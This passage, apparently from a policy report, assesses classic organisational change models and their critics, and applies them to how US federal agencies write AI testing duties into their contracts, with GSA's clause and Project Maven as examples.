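In a 1947 article, the psychologist Kurt Lewin described successful change as unfreezing, moving and freezing (textbooks usually call the last step refreezing). He saw a group's behaviour as a balance of forces. In a factory, for example, the wish for more money pushes output up and the strain of harder work holds it down, so output stays roughly level. The group unfreezes when something upsets that balance, moves as its members change what they do, and freezes when new forces hold the new behaviour in place.

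Burnes (2019), in *The Origins of Lewin's Three Step Model of Change*, notes that Lewin generally preferred to weaken the forces against a change rather than add pressure for it. Suppose few of an agency's AI contracts allow testing. A stricter OMB memorandum would add pressure, while a ready-made test plan would remove one reason for leaving testing out of the contracts.

A requirement that lasted for years while every force opposing it stayed in place would be evidence against Lewin's account. Such a case would be hard to identify because Lewin included unfreezing only "if necessary", and researchers have no agreed way to measure the forces separately from the behaviour.

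#### Kotter's eight steps

Kotter (1995), in *Leading Change*, drew eight steps from watching more than 100 companies try to remake themselves. For several of them he gave a rough sign that an organisation is ready to move on:

1. Create urgency, until about 75 percent of managers find business as usual unacceptable.
2. Form a coalition to lead the change, which in a big company must grow to between 20 and 50 people.
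3. Agree on a vision that someone can explain in five minutes.
4. Communicate it through every channel, including the leaders' own behaviour.
5. Remove obstacles, such as bosses who block the change.
6. Produce clear early successes within 12 to 24 months.
7. Use those successes to tackle bigger problems.
8. Anchor the change in the organisation's culture, which can take five to ten years.

Kotter claimed that skipping steps never produces a satisfying result, so a single lasting success without a strong sense of urgency, for example, would contradict him. In practice, his supporters could reply that the urgency was there but nobody noticed it, and they could blame a failure on too little urgency.

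He also described how slowly one of his most successful cases developed. He and others rated the change in each of seven years on a scale of one to ten, giving scores of 2, 4, 3, 7, 8, 4 and 2. Only 16 of the 30 points came in the first four years, the length of a US presidential term. These scores are one team's judgment of one company, but they suggest why a reform that depends on a single administration may run out of time.

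#### Rogers's stages of adoption

Later editions of *Diffusion of Innovations*, a book by the sociologist Everett Rogers first published in 1962, divide an organisation's adoption of an innovation into five stages. In agenda-setting, people notice a gap between how the organisation performs and how it should. In matching, they look for an innovation that fits the problem and decide whether to adopt it. In redefining and restructuring, they change the innovation and the organisation until the two fit together. In clarifying, wider use makes the innovation's meaning plain to staff. In routinising, the innovation becomes ordinary work and people stop seeing it as new.

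Rogers held that an organisation usually cannot begin a later stage until it has settled the earlier ones. If agencies often adopted a tool first and looked for a problem afterwards, that would count against his claim. His third stage fits AI requirements well, because the Department of Energy and GSA both reshaped OMB's instructions before writing them into contract clauses. But the model has no criterion for when an agency has changed a safety duty so much that it has in effect rejected it.

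#### Prochaska and DiClemente's stages for individuals

James Prochaska and Carlo DiClemente developed their stages of change from a 1983 study of 872 people who were changing their smoking habits without treatment. In the later standard version, a person in precontemplation has no plan to change in the next six months. A person in contemplation is thinking about changing, and one in preparation intends to act within a month. Action covers the first six months of new behaviour, and maintenance covers the time after that. People move forward as they come to see more benefits than drawbacks and gain confidence, and many relapse and go through the stages again.

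If the stages are real, help matched to a person's stage should work better than the same help without matching. Cahill, Lancaster and Green's 2010 review of 41 trials of stage-based help for smokers found four that made this comparison directly, and those four showed no clear advantage for matching.

The model is harder still to apply to an agency, which has no single intention. Its lawyers may be ready to act while its programme managers see no problem. Prochaska and colleagues dealt with this in 2001 by proposing to assess each staff member's readiness. That could help a trainer, but even willing officials cannot test an AI model if the contract denies them access.

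### What the critics found

#### Whether the three steps are Lewin's

In *Unfreezing change as three steps*, Cummings, Bridgman and Brown (2015) compared Lewin's writing with later accounts of it and concluded that he never developed a three-step model of change. In an interview for Social Science Space, *Bringing Foundational Research in from the Cold* (2015), they called his words on the three steps a small summary statement buried in one of his last articles. Management textbooks of the 1970s and 1980s turned that statement into a diagram and named it his classic model. The three researchers think this drew attention away from his more useful work at the Harwood company, which suggested that change goes better when the people it affects take part from the start.

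Burnes replies that only the labels were new in 1947. Since the 1920s, Lewin had studied how children move from one level of behaviour to another and why they slip back. In his 1940s work on groups, he treated change as a loop in which people act, check the effect and only then choose the next step.

Both sides can be largely right. Burnes shows that the ideas have a long history in Lewin's work, but agrees that the usual textbook diagram is simplistic and that Lewin never drew it.

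Burnes's evidence that change naturally follows the three steps is weaker. He cites a comparison of 15 change models, most of which matched Lewin's. But Cummings and colleagues argue that recent models elaborate on the three steps, in which case the agreement shows only that theorists borrowed from one another.

#### Whether the popular models work

In *Successful Organizational Change*, Stouten, Rousseau and De Cremer (2018) examined seven widely used models, including Lewin's and Kotter's. They found that researchers had directly tested only Kotter's, so they broke the models into parts and looked for evidence on each part in 82 articles from two databases and in wider research on behaviour at work.

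| Advice | What Stouten and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Diagnose the problem first | Supported by research on decisions and problem-solving |
| Create urgency | Not supported as a substitute for diagnosis; can cause fear and rigidity |
| Set extreme goals | People tend to reject them or cut corners |
| Form a guiding coalition | Only qualitative case studies |
| Offer a compelling vision | Supported, but little research on which visions people accept |
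| Show early successes | Depends on the measure; short-term results can hide damage to long-term ones |

The finding on urgency may help explain why several agencies removed the high-impact label from systems around OMB's April 2026 deadline. When a deadline is fixed and few testers are available, officials have a reason to reclassify a system instead of testing it.

Evidence that a good diagnosis helps does not show that diagnosis has to come before building a coalition. Defenders of step-by-step advice can still fairly argue that it is useful. Stouten and colleagues ended with ten steps of their own, and Kotter had conceded that his short article made everything sound "a bit too simplistic" and that successful change is messy.

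#### The 70 percent failure rate

Consultants and scholars often justify change models by claiming that 70 percent of change efforts fail. In *Do 70 per cent of all organizational change initiatives really fail?*, Hughes (2011) traced five published instances of the figure and found no valid and reliable evidence behind any of them. One was in a 2000 *Harvard Business Review* article by Michael Beer and Nitin Nohria, who called the figure a "brutal fact" without citing data.

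The claim that most change initiatives fail persisted. In *Reflections* (2022), Hughes complained that the editors of a special journal issue had cited his article four times, including as support for that claim. The journal refused a correction, and its office replied that the editors had cited him as context for a wider debate and that readers can interpret a work in several ways. The reply is unconvincing because one of the sentences Hughes quotes states the failure rate as a fact and cites only him.

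Hughes argued that any single success rate for organisational change would mean little, because people disagree about what a change is, when to judge it and who should judge it. He did not show that most changes succeed. The same disagreements arise over AI requirements. Officials who wrote a testing clause might call it a success once contracts included it, while a claimant would care whether the tests stopped wrongful refusals.

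### Eight factors for government

A model built on companies may miss much of what stops change in an agency, because companies do not have elections or annual appropriations. In 2006, Sergio Fernandez and Hal Rainey reviewed research on successful change and identified eight factors for public bodies. *Patterns of Successful Organizational Change* (Rainey and Fernandez, 2010) sets them out again for federal officials. The examples in the second column apply these factors to AI.

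| Factor | Example for an AI testing duty |
|---|---|
| Ensure the need | Show staff the errors a system made on their own cases |
| Provide a plan | Set dates for the clause, the money and the first test |
| Build internal support | Ask caseworkers and contracting officers to help design the test |
| Secure support at the top | Get backing from a political appointee and a senior career official |
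| Build external support | Explain the duty to congressional committees and affected groups |
| Provide resources | Pay for testers and give reviewers enough time |
| Institutionalise the change | Put the duty into contracts before political leaders change |
| Change related systems too | Bring budgets and security reviews into line with the contract |

Rainey and Fernandez present these as causes of success, and several can operate at once. That suits government better than a fixed sequence, since an agency may need support in Congress to get money, and a working test to win that support. They also stress that career civil servants should lead change, because they stay when appointees leave.

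The factors are so broad that they are hard to disprove. Suppose each one were present in 80 percent of reforms, independently of the others. All eight would be present in only 17 percent of reforms, and at least one would be missing from the other 83 percent, including many that succeeded. Finding a missing factor after a reform fails therefore proves little about why it failed.

Rainey and Fernandez acknowledge that the research behind the list consists mainly of case studies and expert observations. *‘Managing successful change in the public sector’*, a later survey of 680 Italian consultants to public bodies, mostly confirmed the factors but found that some mattered more than others. However, it recorded consultants' opinions, and Deloitte, EY and KPMG, which sell such advice, helped to fund it.

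*The Management of Change in Public Organizations* (Kuipers et al., 2014) reviewed 133 articles and found that they gave little detail on how changes unfolded or what they achieved. Without that detail, nobody can check whether successful agencies went through stages in a particular order.

### Kelman's study of procurement reform

The closest precedent for changing how US contracting officers work is the procurement reform of the 1990s. Steven Kelman, a Harvard professor, led it from 1993 to 1997 as head of OMB's procurement policy office and later studied it in *Unleashing Change* (2005). The reform cut paperwork and gave officials more discretion. For example, staff could buy small items with a government card, and officials could give more weight to a supplier's record on earlier contracts.

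Kelman surveyed about 1,600 frontline contracting staff and interviewed people in buying offices. He found that the reform had supporters from the beginning, contrary to the common belief that officials resist change. These supporters, whom he called the change vanguard, were a minority who already disliked the old system. Many wanted less bureaucracy and more say over their own work.

Support then grew as people used the new methods. Those who got good results wanted to continue, and their colleagues copied them. Methods that had seemed risky also became familiar with time. In Kelman's account, leaders had to give the discontented permission to start, then keep backing the reform long enough for others to come to support it through experience. They did not first have to persuade most of the workforce, though Kotter's 75 percent threshold for managers might suggest otherwise.

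#### What the design cannot show

Kelman surveyed staff after the reform was under way, so he had to rely on their memories of their first reactions. Someone who came to like the new methods may have forgotten disliking them at first. The survey also excluded staff who had left. If 60 of 100 officials liked a reform and 20 of the other 40 left, support among those remaining would rise from 60 to 75 percent without anyone changing their mind.

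The study also had no comparison group. Congress passed new purchasing laws and agencies cut their workforces in the same years, so it is difficult to separate the effect of early use from everything else. The survey measured attitudes and reported behaviour, which cannot show whether the government bought better goods. Kelman had led the reform himself, which gave him unusual access but also a personal stake in the findings.

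His findings are hard to apply to AI safety mainly because his reform mostly removed work, while a testing duty adds it. Officials with purchase cards saw the benefit within days, but an official who runs a 299-case test may spend weeks on it and find nothing wrong. Even when a test stops a bad system, nobody meets the claimants it would have harmed. Early use of AI tests could therefore reduce support for them unless officials make the results visible or remove some other burden in exchange.

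### Placing AI requirements on the stages

To test a staged model, an outsider needs signs that do not depend on officials' moods. The table uses five signs that an outsider can confirm from documents, and applies them to GSA's clause for language models and to Project Maven.

| Sign | Evidence to look for | GSA's clause | Project Maven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy issued | A dated instruction that requires the safeguard | OMB memoranda of April and December 2025 | Began in 2017 without well-defined requirements; OMB's AI memoranda probably do not cover it |
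| Clause drafted | Wording that an officer can put into a contract | First draft in March 2026, final text in September | More detailed data terms in later contracts; performance measures in preparation |
| Money assigned | A budget line or an order for tests | No public figure | Programme funded from the start; no public figure for tests |
| Tests run | Dated results for a named version | GSA tests models for its USAi platform | Compared suppliers through small contracts; error rates not public |
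| Contracts changed | A signed contract or modification | No public report of one with the final text by 28 October 2026 | Changed for data rights; under way for performance |

#### Whether the steps come in order

Maven went through Kotter's stages in almost the reverse order, starting with results and working out later what it wanted from its suppliers. Officials had money and signed contracts before they learned what was missing and wrote better terms. Rogers would instead call this a slow period of redefining.

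GSA followed the expected order more closely, but before it issued the final clause it was already running USAi tests and, by its own account, had put data terms into its ChatGPT agreement.

A larger sample would allow a proper test, using a method the sociologist Louis Guttman developed in the 1940s to check whether yes-or-no items form a sequence. Five signs can occur in 32 combinations, and only six of them fit a strict order: none, the first, the first two, and so on up to all five. If a coin toss decided whether each sign was present, about 19 percent of agencies would fit the order by chance. A much higher share would support the model.

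Researchers would also need to know when each sign appeared, because an agency with all five fits the pattern whatever order it acquired them in. They would need better budget data too. GSA must be paying for its USAi tests somehow, so the blank in its row means only that the figure is not public.

#### Whether a new administration sends agencies backwards

Kotter warned that one poor choice of successor can undo a decade of work. In two companies he watched, signs of renewal began to fade within two years of a new chief executive's arrival. He thought change needs five to ten years to become part of an organisation's culture, and the Biden administration's AI memoranda lasted about a year or less. On his theory, the 2025 change of president should have wiped out most of their effect.

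The replacements kept many of the same duties, at least on paper. They dropped the instruction on incident reports but widened the one on testing, so an agency could go backwards on incident reporting and forwards on testing in the same week.

Reversals also happen without an election, as the 2026 pause in defence cybersecurity certification showed. A model that puts the whole agency through a single sequence of stages cannot describe any of this well.

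#### Whether an agency can be at several stages at once

Large agencies are almost always at more than one stage at once. Veterans Affairs said in 2026 that its deployed high-impact AI uses met OMB's minimum practices, yet it was not systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases. The Department of Energy had a contract clause for language models but had excluded from it the contractors that run most of its laboratories.

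It makes more sense to assign a stage to each duty in each contract than to the whole agency, and then count the contracts at each stage. Suppose an agency has 50 AI contracts and its testing policy covers all of them. Forty give it the right to test, 12 of those have money for tests, and the agency ran a test under nine last year. Describing the agency as "at the implementation stage" would hide the fact that 28 contracts include the right to test but no money to do it. More legal drafting could help at most the ten contracts that lack the right.

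### What a reformer can still use

The models are more useful as lists of things that go wrong than as timetables. Their best advice for AI safety is probably Lewin's preference for removing obstacles, since officials at all five agencies in GAO's review said they lacked experts. Unlike another memorandum, a shared test design or a borrowed statistician addresses that shortage.

Participation has reasonable support too, though its effects vary. Stouten and colleagues found that taking part in a change does not reliably increase people's commitment to it, but tends to improve their attitudes when they consider the process fair. They also cite research in which employees were 43 percent less likely to retaliate against or resist a change if they got an explanation, though a poor explanation was worse than none. An agency that adds a ten-minute review to every refused claim should therefore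 show its caseworkers real errors that the review would have caught.

Kelman's findings suggest starting with the offices that already want tests, because their results can persuade others. If an agency measures success by counting signed clauses, it can report success without having tested anything, which is the kind of early victory Kotter warned about. He watched ten companies declare victory when their first big project ended, and within two more years the useful changes had slowly disappeared. A count of wrongful refusals that tests found and suppliers fixed would be harder to achieve but much more convincing.

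Punctuated equilibrium implies that reformers cannot choose when leaders will pay attention, but they know the date of the next change of president. Fernandez and Rainey advise institutionalising a change before political leaders move on, which gives US agencies until 20 January 2029. An agency whose contracts have yearly options can use at least two renewals before then to add a right to test. A new president could not remove that right from a signed contract by withdrawing a memorandum.
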